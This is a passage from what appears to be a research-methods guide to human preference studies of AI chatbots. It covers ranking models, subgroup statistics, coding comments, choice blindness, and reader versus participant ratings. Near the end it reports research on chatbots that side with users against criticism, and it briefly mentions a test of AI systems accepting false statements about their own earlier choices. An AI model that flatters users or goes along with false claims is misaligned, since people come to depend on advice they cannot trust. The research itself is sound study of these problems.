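If chatbots A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. The model can therefore rank chatbots even if some pairs are never compared directly. *PANEL* (2026), a free platform for studies in which people judge AI output, reports these strengths along with plain win rates.

A model that gives each chatbot a single strength can't represent group preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of participants rank the chatbots A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each participant is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The model gives all three chatbots the same strength and so predicts an even split for every pair, when the actual split is two to one.

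Disagreement between people can make a ranking misleading even when it doesn't produce a cycle. If 60% of people rank the chatbots A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A, the model puts B second, although it is nobody's favourite. That ranking is reasonable for a company that wants a safe second choice. But a company that plans to offer two chatbots and let users pick would give everyone their favourite by offering A and C, and the top two in the ranking are A and B.

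Experts can also fall into groups that judge replies differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health, and only about 27% of the variance in single ratings reflected differences between the replies. The experts' disagreements followed their different clinical approaches, including their views of what an AI should do at all. Adding more experts with each approach would make the average rating more precise, but it still wouldn't describe any expert's opinion.

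Two checks catch most of these problems. Researchers can compare the predicted and actual win rates for every pair, which reveals the cycle, and they can fit the model separately to groups that might disagree. The second example requires separate fits because the pairwise results alone don't show that one group consistently prefers C. The basic model also treats every comparison as independent, so its reported margins of error have the problems already described. One remedy is to resample people and situations from the data many times and refit the model to each sample.

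### Claims about subgroups

Suppose an explanation raises acceptance by 12 points among parents and 6 points among everyone else, with a standard error of 5 in each group. The difference between these effects is 6 points with a standard error of about 7, so there is no good evidence that the effects differ, even though only the one among parents is statistically significant. The researcher has to test the difference directly, by adding an interaction between explanation and parenthood to the model.

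Detecting a difference in an effect between two groups usually takes many more people than detecting the overall effect. If the groups are the same size, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

Comparing many subgroups also produces false discoveries. If a researcher tries ten independent subgroup comparisons and none of the differences is real, the chance of at least one reaching *P* < .05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Multiple comparisons don't explain the education gap in the first phase in Bangalore, because its *P* value is below .001 and stays well below .05 after correction for the four characteristics that Raghunath and colleagues examined. But the gap comes from only three illnesses, and graduates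 might have had no special preference with three others.

### Preregistration and sample size

Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can find a statistically significant result in almost any study. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed this with simulations and two small experiments that reached a necessarily false conclusion. Studies of AI advice leave many such choices open. The researcher can count people or individual choices (the two methods gave different gains in Bangalore), drop ties or split them, and exclude participants who were too fast or who forgot the source label.

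Preregistration means publishing these decisions before collecting data. A useful plan states the main comparison, the counting rule, the exclusions and the few subgroups that matter, and explains how the researcher picked the situations. Preregistration doesn't fix a weak design, such as one with only one transcript per condition.

Unplanned analyses are still worthwhile if researchers label them as unplanned. One of the most useful is to repeat the analysis with each rater or situation left out in turn. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports that an AI beat human audiologists by 1.35 points on a combined score across 58 simulated cases. The lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 whichever of the four raters the researchers left out, so no single rater was responsible for it. However, four raters are a small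 sample of the people who might have judged the cases.

The plan should also justify the sample size. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If each person makes one choice in one fixed situation, detecting a true share of 60% takes about 200 people and detecting 55% takes about 780. When the researcher wants to generalise across situations, adding people may not be enough. With three situations, a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between them and a true average of 60%, power can't exceed about 21% however many people take part. Reaching 80% takes at least 18 situations, and a few more with a realistic number of participants.

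Researchers tend to focus on recruiting participants and neglect the number of items those participants judge. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on detecting lies in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge. As a rule of thumb, they suggest adding to whichever sample is smaller, unless the other varies much more. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* describes simulation work suggesting that a study may need over 100 items to detect small effects, which is a strong reason to give each participant only some of them.

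Collecting more answers per item can also be better than adding items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that accounting for differences between raters raises *P* values, and that collecting more responses per item is an efficient way to reach significance when the measure captures the whole spread of opinion. A pilot with a dozen varied situations and 50 people would give a rough idea of whether answers vary more between situations or between people.

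The same reasoning applies to repeating a study. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing new materials as well as new participants, and often more of them. A second team that showed the original screenshots to another 200 people in Bangalore would find out whether they produced the same choices. The team would have to create new screenshots to find out whether explanations help with other illnesses.

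## Combining preference counts with the reasons people give

If 60 of 100 people preferred the cautious reply to Dana, a developer can't learn from that count what was wrong with the bold one. Researchers therefore often ask participants to explain their choice in their own words (a rationale) or interview some of them. A study that combines these explanations with counts is a mixed-methods study.

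### Three designs

*Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* describes three basic designs. In one of them, the convergent design, researchers collect the counts and the reasons in parallel and compare them. A transcript study with a comment box under each choice works this way. It is cheap, and participants explain their choices while the replies are still fresh, but researchers can't ask them what they meant. The comparison is easier if both kinds of data concern the same thing. For example, *The Iterative Convergent Design for Mobile Health Usability Testing* describes comparing usability scores with users' perceptions.

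In an explanatory sequential design, the counts come first and interviews help explain them. *Investigation of Barriers and Facilitators to Medication Adherence* surveyed patients with type 2 diabetes, interviewed some of them, and used the interviews to interpret the statistically significant survey results. This design suits a surprising result, like the education gap in Bangalore, because the researcher can choose interviewees from each side of the gap. Interviewees may have forgotten the material by the interview, so it helps to show it to them again.

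An exploratory sequential design starts with interviews and uses them to build the study that produces the counts. Before writing the vignette about Dana, a researcher could interview a dozen people who have asked a chatbot whether to resign. If several of them worried about losing health insurance, the vignette should say whether Dana would lose hers. The researcher can learn of the worry from a dozen interviews, though not how common it is.

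*Mixed Methods Research on Family Caregiving for Stroke Survivors*, a 2026 review, found that some researchers gave no reason for combining methods, and that studies varied in how deeply they integrated them. It helps to decide in advance what to conclude if the comments and the preference counts disagree, because they often do.

### Coding comments

To count reasons, researchers first have to sort them into themes, which is called coding. They can define the themes beforehand, which suits a study with a specific hypothesis, or develop them from the comments (inductive coding), which can reveal reasons nobody expected. Huang (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, used inductive coding on comments from people who look after children. Two researchers independently coded 250 comments and discussed their differences until they agreed on a codebook. Both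 then applied it to another 100 comments to measure their agreement, and one coded the rest.

A codebook defines each theme, with examples and rules for what to include and exclude. In Dana's case, the theme "risk" might include any remark that she could run out of money or fail to find work, but exclude remarks that the chatbot sounded careless. Coders should not know which reply the participant chose unless they need to know it to understand the comment. If they know, they may read caution into a vague comment because its writer chose the cautious reply.

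Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 comments mentions risk:

| | Coder B: mentions risk | Coder B: doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: mentions risk | 30 | 12 |
| Coder A: doesn't | 8 | 50 |

They agree on 80 comments, but they would agree on many even if they coded at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Coder A finds risk in 42% of comments and coder B in 38%, so *p*ₑ = 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.62 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Huang's coders reached 0.68, which researchers conventionally call substantial.

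Raw agreement is especially misleading for rare themes. If, out of 100 comments, both coders find a theme in one, coder A alone finds it in three, coder B alone finds it in two, and neither finds it in the other 94, they agree 95% of the time but kappa is only 0.26. Researchers should report kappa for each theme they intend to count. When kappa is low, the theme's definition is usually unclear, and the coders should revise it and test it on new comments.

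Some qualitative researchers don't aim for agreement between coders. In reflexive thematic analysis, developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, a theme is the researcher's interpretation of a pattern of meaning, and the researcher's own perspective is part of the analysis. Two good analysts could reasonably produce different themes from the same interviews, so kappa is not a sensible measure of quality. This approach is useful for understanding what people in Dana's position think a good adviser owes them, but it is a poor basis for reporting that 36% of participants mentioned risk. That percentage is only meaningful if another coder would have reached roughly the same figure.

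### Setting themes beside choices

After coding the comments, researchers can put the themes and the numbers in one table, called a joint display. *Web-Based Nursing Intervention to Promote Physical Activity Among Older Adults* describes four steps for making one: listing the data, matching numbers with related comments, checking the matches, and comparing them to draw broader conclusions. *Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods* recommends looking for places where the comments confirm, add to, or contradict the numbers.

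For a choice between two replies, the most useful joint display shows how often each theme appears among the people who chose each reply. For example:

| Theme in the comment | Chose the cautious reply (60 people) | Chose the bold reply (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's savings | 36 (60%) | 24 (60%) |
| Whether the chatbot asked about her situation | 21 (35%) | 4 (10%) |
| Dana already has another offer | 2 (3%) | 10 (25%) |

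Savings are the most common theme in the reasons people gave, but they don't distinguish the two groups. Some people thought four months of savings was too little to resign on, and others thought it was plenty. The chatbot's questions are a more promising explanation for why more people preferred the cautious reply, although people who already preferred it may have been looking for something to praise.

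The bottom row shows a misunderstanding, since Dana has no other offer. Without the 12 people who mentioned one, the cautious reply would have received 58 of 88 choices, or 66%. But others may have made the same mistake without mentioning it, so the researcher should rewrite the vignette and repeat the study instead of excluding the 12 people.

### Urgency, effort and help with emails

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) directly compared people's reasons with their choices. They used GPT-5 to write 16 scenarios in which a project manager at a technology company receives a request. Each request combined four features: it was urgent or not, took much or little effort to answer, came from an important or less important sender, and was routine or new. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios,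 chose the scenario in each pair where they would rather have AI draft the reply, and explained why. After making these choices, 750 in total, they ranked the four features by importance.

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how strongly people wanted help with each email, then correlated these estimates with the emails' features. Effort had the strongest correlation, at 0.597. The sender's importance and whether the request was routine each had a correlation of 0.244, which was not statistically significant, and urgency had almost no correlation. Yet urgency was the most common theme in the rationales, appearing in 20.3% of them, and participants ranked it as the most important feature.

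Lai and colleagues overstate this when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. Participants ranked effort a very close second to urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06. Urgency was the most common theme in their rationales partly because the codebook split effort into several themes. "Complexity of drafting" appeared in 14.7% of rationales and "task simplicity" (the email was too easy to need AI) in 12.8%. Few rationales had more than one theme, so at least 25% must have mentioned one of these two. If the codebook had used a single theme for effort, that theme would have been the most common.

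The researchers also argue that people exaggerated urgency in hindsight, because 66% mentioned it when they described their decisions at the end. But the 66% is a percentage of people, while the 20.3% is a percentage of choices. If everyone had a 20.3% chance of mentioning urgency in each choice, about 97% would mention it at least once in 15 choices. Someone who considered urgency in three choices would be right to include it in a summary of all 15.

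Urgency may have mattered despite the near-zero correlation. With only 16 emails, the margin of error is about 0.5 either way. Urgency could also have pushed people in opposite directions. An urgent request for a familiar report might make AI attractive because it is fast, while an urgent request about a new regulation might make it unattractive because there is no time to check the draft. On average, people did want help with urgent routine emails more than with urgent new ones, but the interaction was not statistically significant. A participant who wrote "it's due in an hour" may have correctly explained that choice even if urgency made no difference on average. Researchers could check whether people who cited urgency had picked the more urgent email, although both emails were equally urgent in 56 of the 120 possible pairs.

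The effect of effort is more convincing, but the scenarios may have exaggerated it. In one low-effort scenario, a colleague asks for a copy of yesterday's slides, which leaves almost nothing for AI to write. All the choices were also hypothetical, so what Lai and colleagues call behaviour is a stated preference. A person with a real deadline might use AI more, or might answer from habit without considering AI.

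Lai and colleagues also tested what would happen if a developer relied on the rankings. A rule that followed the rankings, giving urgency 40% of the weight and effort 30%, predicted 57.7% of choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights based on the choices predicted 61.3%. The choice-based weights had an advantage because they came from the same choices they were used to predict. Even so, the result is a reason for developers to test when people want help instead of relying on preferences they enter on a settings page.

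### What caregivers said and what predicted their satisfaction

In Huang's study, 191 caregivers in the United States first rated the importance of eight qualities in a chatbot's medical answers. Each caregiver then read six GPT-4o answers to questions about children's infections. The answers came in brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic styles. Caregivers rated each answer on the same eight qualities and on overall satisfaction, and commented on it, for a total of 1,146 evaluations.

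A cumulative link mixed model estimated how strongly each rating predicted satisfaction with the other ratings held constant. An odds ratio of 2 means that one more point on a rating doubled the odds of a higher satisfaction rating.

| Quality | Importance before reading any answers | Odds ratio for satisfaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) |
| Thoroughness (depth) | Middle | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) |
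| Accuracy | High | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) |
| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) |
| Credibility | High | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Empathy and warmth | Lowest | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) |
| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth) | Middle | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) |

More than 80% of caregivers said accuracy and credibility were highly important, but usefulness and thoroughness predicted their satisfaction better. Caregivers could still be right that accuracy matters. They rated the answers' accuracy above 4 out of 5 on average, so the model mostly compares answers that seemed fairly accurate with answers that seemed very accurate, and can't show how caregivers would have reacted to an answer they knew was wrong. The intervals for usefulness and accuracy also overlap, and "useful" is nearly a synonym for "satisfactory".

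The comments helped explain why covering more topics didn't seem to matter. Caregivers praised an answer for getting straight to the point in 159 of the 443 positive comments. They complained about length in 120 of the 415 negative comments, and about a lack of detail in 116. The researchers read these 116 more closely and found that caregivers usually wanted something specific, such as when to see a doctor, where the information came from or why the advice made sense. One said that a bare list "seemed like the Temu answer to an Amazon question". A developer who saw only the count of 116 might have made every answer longer, which would have annoyed many of the people who complained.

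The comments also showed disagreements that an average would hide. Caregivers praised a warm tone in 118 comments, but found answers too cold in 77 and too empathetic in 37. Eighteen people didn't want a chatbot to express any empathy. Many caregivers welcomed a disclaimer when the advice was about a dose or a serious symptom, but some found it patronising when the question was simple.

### Whether people know why they chose

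Psychologists have long disputed whether people can report the causes of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, they give one that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. On this view, the reason is correct only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

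In their best-known demonstration, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

People also said they were influenced by things that had made no difference. In another experiment, students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing it didn't noticeably change the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, which supports the idea that both groups relied on a general theory of what moves readers. Participants in a transcript study could similarly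 credit a chatbot's apology or its list of sources with an effect it didn't have.

In a third experiment, students watched a teacher with a European accent who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version rated his accent and mannerisms as more irritating and said that these had lowered their opinion of him. In fact, their low opinion of him had made his accent and mannerisms seem more irritating. Caregivers who liked an answer overall may likewise have rated it more useful, so Huang's odds ratios don't show how much a more useful answer would raise satisfaction.

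In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) argued that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively and that demand effects could explain their data. For example, a shopper might deny that an item's position mattered because they didn't want to look foolish. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

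*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection, that the stocking experiment tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, while introspection concerns the decision process. A shopper might accurately remember comparing the fabric and settling on the last pair without knowing why it appealed. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help developers much, because they ask for reasons so they can learn what caused the choice.

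Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people will explain a choice they never made. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In some trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the other photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they reported afterwards. When they missed a swap, their explanations were as confident and detailed as those for real choices, and some described features that only the substituted face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

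In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test with pairs of AI replies. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs, and four times they saw the reply they had rejected under a heading that labelled it as their choice. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, but their explanations clearly drew on the substituted reply in only 21%. In another 34.5%, the explanation fitted the reply they had originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to fit either one in particular.

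Some participants may also notice a swap and say nothing, perhaps because they assume they clicked the wrong button. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured participants' pupils to look for this covert detection, and Wu cites their work as evidence that it sometimes happens. For ordinary studies, a simple precaution is to keep both replies on the screen, with the chosen one marked, while participants write their reasons, and to let them correct their choice.

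*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of self-reports. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine listed features, then reported how much each feature had mattered. The researchers also estimated how much each feature mattered from each person's choices. The average correlation between the reports and the estimates was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned more for accurate answers, did worse than that person, with correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that observers can't work out.

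However, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the conditions favoured accuracy. Participants saw the features in a table, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, had GPT-5 work urgency and effort into the stories without naming them. In a chatbot transcript, tone, length or position on the screen may cause a preference, and readers are even less likely to identify these causes. A participant who says "I chose it because it mentioned her savings" is probably more reliable than one who says "I chose it because it felt more professional".

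### What rationales are still good for

People can usually report what they understood a reply to say, even when they are wrong about why they chose it. Rationales are therefore a good way to find misreadings, such as the belief that Dana had a job offer. A single comment can show that a sentence is ambiguous.

They can also reveal factors the researcher hadn't planned to study. In the email study, 28% of participants said at the end that they had considered whether the information needed for a reply was available. The researchers had not varied this, but availability may well differ between a quick confirmation and a quarterly report, so part of the effect attributed to effort may be due to availability.

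Rationales can also show that a study left out an option people wanted. Participants in the email study had to choose one email from each pair, but some wrote that a task was too simple for AI, so "neither" would have been a useful third answer. Several caregivers said they would have preferred a short answer and then the chance to ask for more, which no single prepared answer could offer.

Preference counts and stated reasons don't establish what caused the preferences, but they suggest what to test next. If caregivers say that disclaimers are patronising in answers to simple questions, researchers can add the same disclaimer to a random half of the answers about colds and a random half of those about doses. Comparing ratings with and without the disclaimer for each topic will show whether it has the effect the caregivers described.

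### Rationales written by AI

Participants who use a chatbot to complete a survey are most likely to need it for the comment box, where they have to write. An AI-written comment may be more misleading than a random click. A language model can generate a sensible reason for almost any choice because its training data includes many explanations of why people like things. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people produce many of their own reasons in a similar way, so an AI-written reason may be hard to recognise from its content.

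AI-written rationales can also distort the counts. Suppose 10 of 100 comments come from a chatbot that always praises a reply for being safe, and 20% of the other 90 also mention safety. The theme will then appear in 28% of comments. A chatbot that lists four reasons where most people give one will inflate several themes.

To limit AI-written comments, researchers can use the usual online survey checks on typing and hidden text, and can also ask for a short spoken reason. Making the comment optional removes much of the incentive to use AI, but some people with something useful to say will skip it. A polished comment may still express the participant's own reason, so researchers should publish the theme counts with and without the comments suspected of being AI-written.

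### Language models as coders

Language models can code thousands of comments in minutes, but their reliability depends on the task. In Wu's study, two models judged whether participants had said that the reply on the screen wasn't the one they chose, and agreed perfectly (*κ* = 1.00). In another part of the study, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether AI systems had accepted a false statement about their own earlier choice. They agreed 95.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.77 because most cases fell into the same category, which made chance agreement high.

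It was harder to decide which of two replies an explanation referred to. Four models coded the explanations, and a manual check changed three of the codes. A second round with three more models then changed 13, and the category under review ended up with only 42 explanations. Wu acknowledges that having people validate a sample would increase confidence in these results. Agreement between models can't replace that check, because models can make the same mistake.

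Lai and colleagues used a language model both to develop the themes and to apply them. They reviewed its work at each stage but report no agreement statistic in their account of the coding. They also gave the model the two emails and the participant's choice along with each rationale. This can help it interpret a comment like "this one is more complicated", but it could also lead the model to find urgency in a vague comment because the chosen email was urgent.

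Even a fairly accurate model can badly overcount a rare theme. Suppose it finds 90% of the comments that contain a theme and wrongly marks 5% of those that don't. If 20% of comments contain the theme, the model will mark 22%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if only 2% contain it, the model will mark 6.7%, more than three times the true share. In the email study, the theme "ease of verification" appeared in only 1.3% of rationales, or about ten, so a few coding errors could have substantially raised or lowered that count.

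To measure these errors, two people can code a random sample of the comments, settle their disagreements and compare the result with the model's codes for each theme. If the sample is large enough to estimate both error rates, the researcher can correct the total:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate)/(detection rate − false positive rate).

In the example, (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) recovers the true 2%. The researcher should also check whether the error rates are similar for people who chose different replies. A model that detects "risk" more readily in comments from people who chose the cautious reply would make risk look like the reason for their choice.

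## Reading a conversation compared with taking part in one

Most of the choices and reasons discussed so far came from people judging somebody else's conversation. These are third-party ratings, while first-party ratings come from the person who took part. Researchers often use third-party ratings to predict first-party ones, partly because hundreds of people can read a conversation that only one person had.

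### What a reader lacks

Suppose Dana is a real person who has just spent ten minutes asking a chatbot whether to resign. Someone who reads the saved conversation sees the same words, but has no job at stake and can't check the advice against things she never typed, such as how her manager speaks to her. A reader who wants to know about health insurance can't ask. The effort of typing out her situation may also make Dana value the advice more, or resent it more if it is poor. And because the replies are addressed to her, "That sounds exhausting" may comfort her after she has described a terrible week, but seem like a stock phrase to a reader.

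These differences probably matter most when the chatbot asks questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, interviewed 33 people who discussed their own health questions with a chatbot. Participants valued being asked for details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a later experiment, 130 people each talked to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and to a version the researchers had trained to ask for context. They rated the questioning version more helpful and better tailored to their concerns. That version also had a different screen layout, so the questions may not fully explain the higher ratings.

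A good question can show a person with back pain that something they hadn't thought to mention is important, while someone reading the conversation may see the same question as a delay. This is a guess, because Sayres and colleagues didn't ask outsiders to rate the conversations.

### Outsiders rating the same conversations

The most direct way to compare participants' ratings with outsiders' ratings is to have outsiders rate conversations that the participants have already rated. By 2022, several groups, including Mina Lee and colleagues in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, had argued that participants' ratings are the best available guide to how people perceive a system. Svikhnushina and Pu knew of no study that had compared the two kinds of rating for chatbots, so they ran one and reported it in *Online vs Offline* (2024).

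Svikhnushina and Pu started with 1,920 conversations between people and four chatbots that predate ChatGPT. The people had played a character in an emotional situation and then rated each chatbot. In October 2023, the researchers had Mechanical Turk workers read the same conversations and answer the same questions, with three readers for each conversation.

The readers barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for overall quality. The correlation between readers' and participants' ratings was only 0.32 for single conversations. It was 0.97 for average scores, but this may not show that outsiders can compare chatbots. It apparently comes from only eight averages (four chatbots, each in happy and unhappy situations), and one chatbot stood well apart from the others, which can by itself produce a very high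 correlation. When the researchers compared only the order of the scores, the correlation fell to 0.61 and was not statistically significant. The readers' ratings also did not show the clear difference between happy and unhappy situations found in the participants' own ratings.

Part of the disagreement about single conversations is noise, which more readers would reduce. If one reader's ratings have reliability *r*, the average of *k* readers has reliability

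*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If we treat the alpha of 0.11 as *r*, three readers have a combined reliability of 0.27. The expected correlation between their average and any other measure is then at most √0.27, or about 0.52, even if readers on the whole perceived exactly what participants felt. By the same rough calculation, 20 readers per conversation would have raised the correlation with participants from 0.32 to about 0.52, and an unlimited number would have raised it to about 0.62. The gap between 0.62 and a perfect correlation comes from differences in perspective and noise in the participants' own ratings, which extra readers can't remove.

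GPT-4, given detailed instructions, reached 0.58 on the same conversations. Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that it approximates users' judgments better than human readers do. But GPT-4 may just have been more consistent than three hurried readers, since a very large panel of readers might also score close to 0.58.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Old chatbots often wrote replies that any reader could see made no sense, while current ones differ from one another in subtler ways. The participants were also acting, so neither they nor the readers had the problem under discussion. People with real problems might disagree with readers even more.

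A newer study, *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), tested how far readers agree with one another. Its 117 participants read conversations in which one person recommended films to another, imagined being the person who wanted a film, and rated 18 qualities. A single reader's reliability was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.15 for rapport. By the formula above, a reliability of 0.7 would require about six readers per conversation for satisfaction and about 14 for rapport.

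The readers' ratings of satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy also rose and fell together. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which one general impression determines all the answers. A transcript study that reports higher trust, satisfaction and willingness to use a chatbot may therefore have measured one reaction three times. The film-seekers never gave ratings, so we can't tell whether the readers' impressions were right, or whether taking part would have helped people rate these things separately.

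Feelings are especially hard for outsiders to infer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in their posts with the emotions readers saw there. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45. Averaged across emotions, readers from the writer's own group detected 29% of the cases that writers reported, and other readers detected 24%. A researcher who wants to know whether Dana felt reassured should therefore ask her if possible.

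### Patients and people who imagine being patients

Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer. *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* (van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues, 2012) reviews 34 studies in which analogue patients watched filmed consultations. The viewers generally liked what real patients like, including empathy, listening and attention to the patient's own concerns. The reviewers conclude that the perceptions of analogue and real patients largely overlap.

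This conclusion mostly comes from comparing separate bodies of research. None of the 34 studies asked viewers and the filmed patients the same questions about the same consultation. The closest two compared viewers' impressions of silent clips with the patients' satisfaction. In one, patients were more satisfied with nurses whom viewers saw as caring and unhurried. In the other, 12 students watched 20-second clips of doctors, and their impressions were unrelated to patients' satisfaction. van Vliet and colleagues suggest that the students may have been too young to judge on behalf of older patients. A 20-second silent clip also gives viewers very little information.

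In two studies, cancer survivors and people who had never had cancer reacted similarly to films of cancer consultations. This is encouraging for researchers who can't recruit patients, because it shows that having had an illness may not change how people judge a film. But both groups were watching, so the studies don't show whether people would react the same way if they took part in the consultation.

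In one of the few apparent disagreements between viewers and patients, viewers disliked doctors who gave a lot of information while delivering bad news, although patients mostly value information. Even this disagreement is uncertain, because patients often report being told too much at such times.

Patients tend to rate their doctors so highly that their ratings leave hardly any room to distinguish a good doctor from an excellent one, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Viewers avoided this problem. Their evaluations averaged 54.28 on a scale from 0 to 100 across 20 of the studies, while a separate meta-analysis of patients' satisfaction found an average of 80.00. These averages aren't fully comparable, because many of the films deliberately showed a cold or domineering doctor.

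The review also describes a comparison that avoids this difficulty, in which patients and viewers rated the same consultations from 1 to 6. Patients averaged 5.8 and viewers 4.0, or 96 and 60 on the 0–100 scale. The two sets of ratings were still correlated once the researchers allowed for the patients' scores being bunched near the top.

Viewers' ratings may therefore show more reliably than patients' ratings which of two doctors communicates better, but give a poor estimate of how satisfied patients are. The same could be true of people who read chatbot transcripts, though the gap between readers' and users' ratings may be smaller. Patients may rate a doctor generously because they depend on that doctor or want to be polite, and people have less reason to be polite to a chatbot.

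### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues' research on chatbots that side with their users compares reading with live chat in detail. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 keeps the same estimates for the original vignette and live studies and adds a second vignette study of 801 people, half of whom were told that a person had written the reply. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after a reply that supported the user than after a critical one.

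| Rating from 1 to 7 (trust from 0 to 7) | First vignette study | Second vignette study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

These are regression estimates, so they differ slightly from the differences between averages. Every effect has the same direction in all three studies and is smallest in live chat. There, the effect on people's belief that they were in the right was half as large as in the first vignette study, and the effect on repairing the conflict was little more than a third as large. The effects on opinions of the adviser shrank less, and those reductions could be due to chance. Readers may be better at predicting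 what users will think of a chatbot than what users will think of themselves.

This evidence does not justify halving the results of other vignette studies. The second vignette study used the same machine-sounding replies as the first, yet its effect on ratings of being in the right was 0.52 points smaller. That difference is as large as the one between the second vignette study and live chat. The effect in live chat is still smaller than in either vignette study by more than chance would easily explain, but the ratio is uncertain.

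We can estimate the group averages from the published differences and percentages. After a supportive reply, people rated themselves (or the character they were imagining) at about 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 for being in the right in the three studies. After a critical reply, the averages were about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank almost entirely because the ratings after criticism were higher. Readers accepted that a character was in the wrong more readily than live participants accepted it about themselves.

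Willingness to repair the conflict followed a different pattern. After criticism, it was similar in all three studies, at about 5.2, 4.9 and 4.9. After support, it was about 3.7 and 3.9 among readers but 4.4 in live chat. Perhaps people hesitate to let a chatbot talk them out of making peace with someone they know.

However, the studies differed in the kind of conflict, as well as in format and whose conflict it was. For the vignettes, Cheng and colleagues chose four Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Live participants described ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and nobody had established who was at fault. Some may have rejected the criticism because it was unfair.

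The criticism in the vignettes followed the arguments of a person who had read the post, whereas in live chat the researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Participants who knew the full story had eight rounds to notice weaknesses in this criticism and argue back. The participants also differed, since 881 of the 1,713 people recruited for the live study didn't pass the screening, which required a conflict very similar to one of four examples.

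None of the studies had a neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show whether support made people more self-righteous or criticism made them less so.

Researchers could run a cleaner test by saving each live conversation and showing it to another person, who would first read the user's own account of the conflict. The user and the reader would then answer the same questions about the conversation. If each reader judged only one conversation, the user and reader would differ only in that the user had the conflict and took part in the conversation. A third group, who received a prepared reply to their own conflict, would help separate the effect of having the conflict from the effect of taking part.

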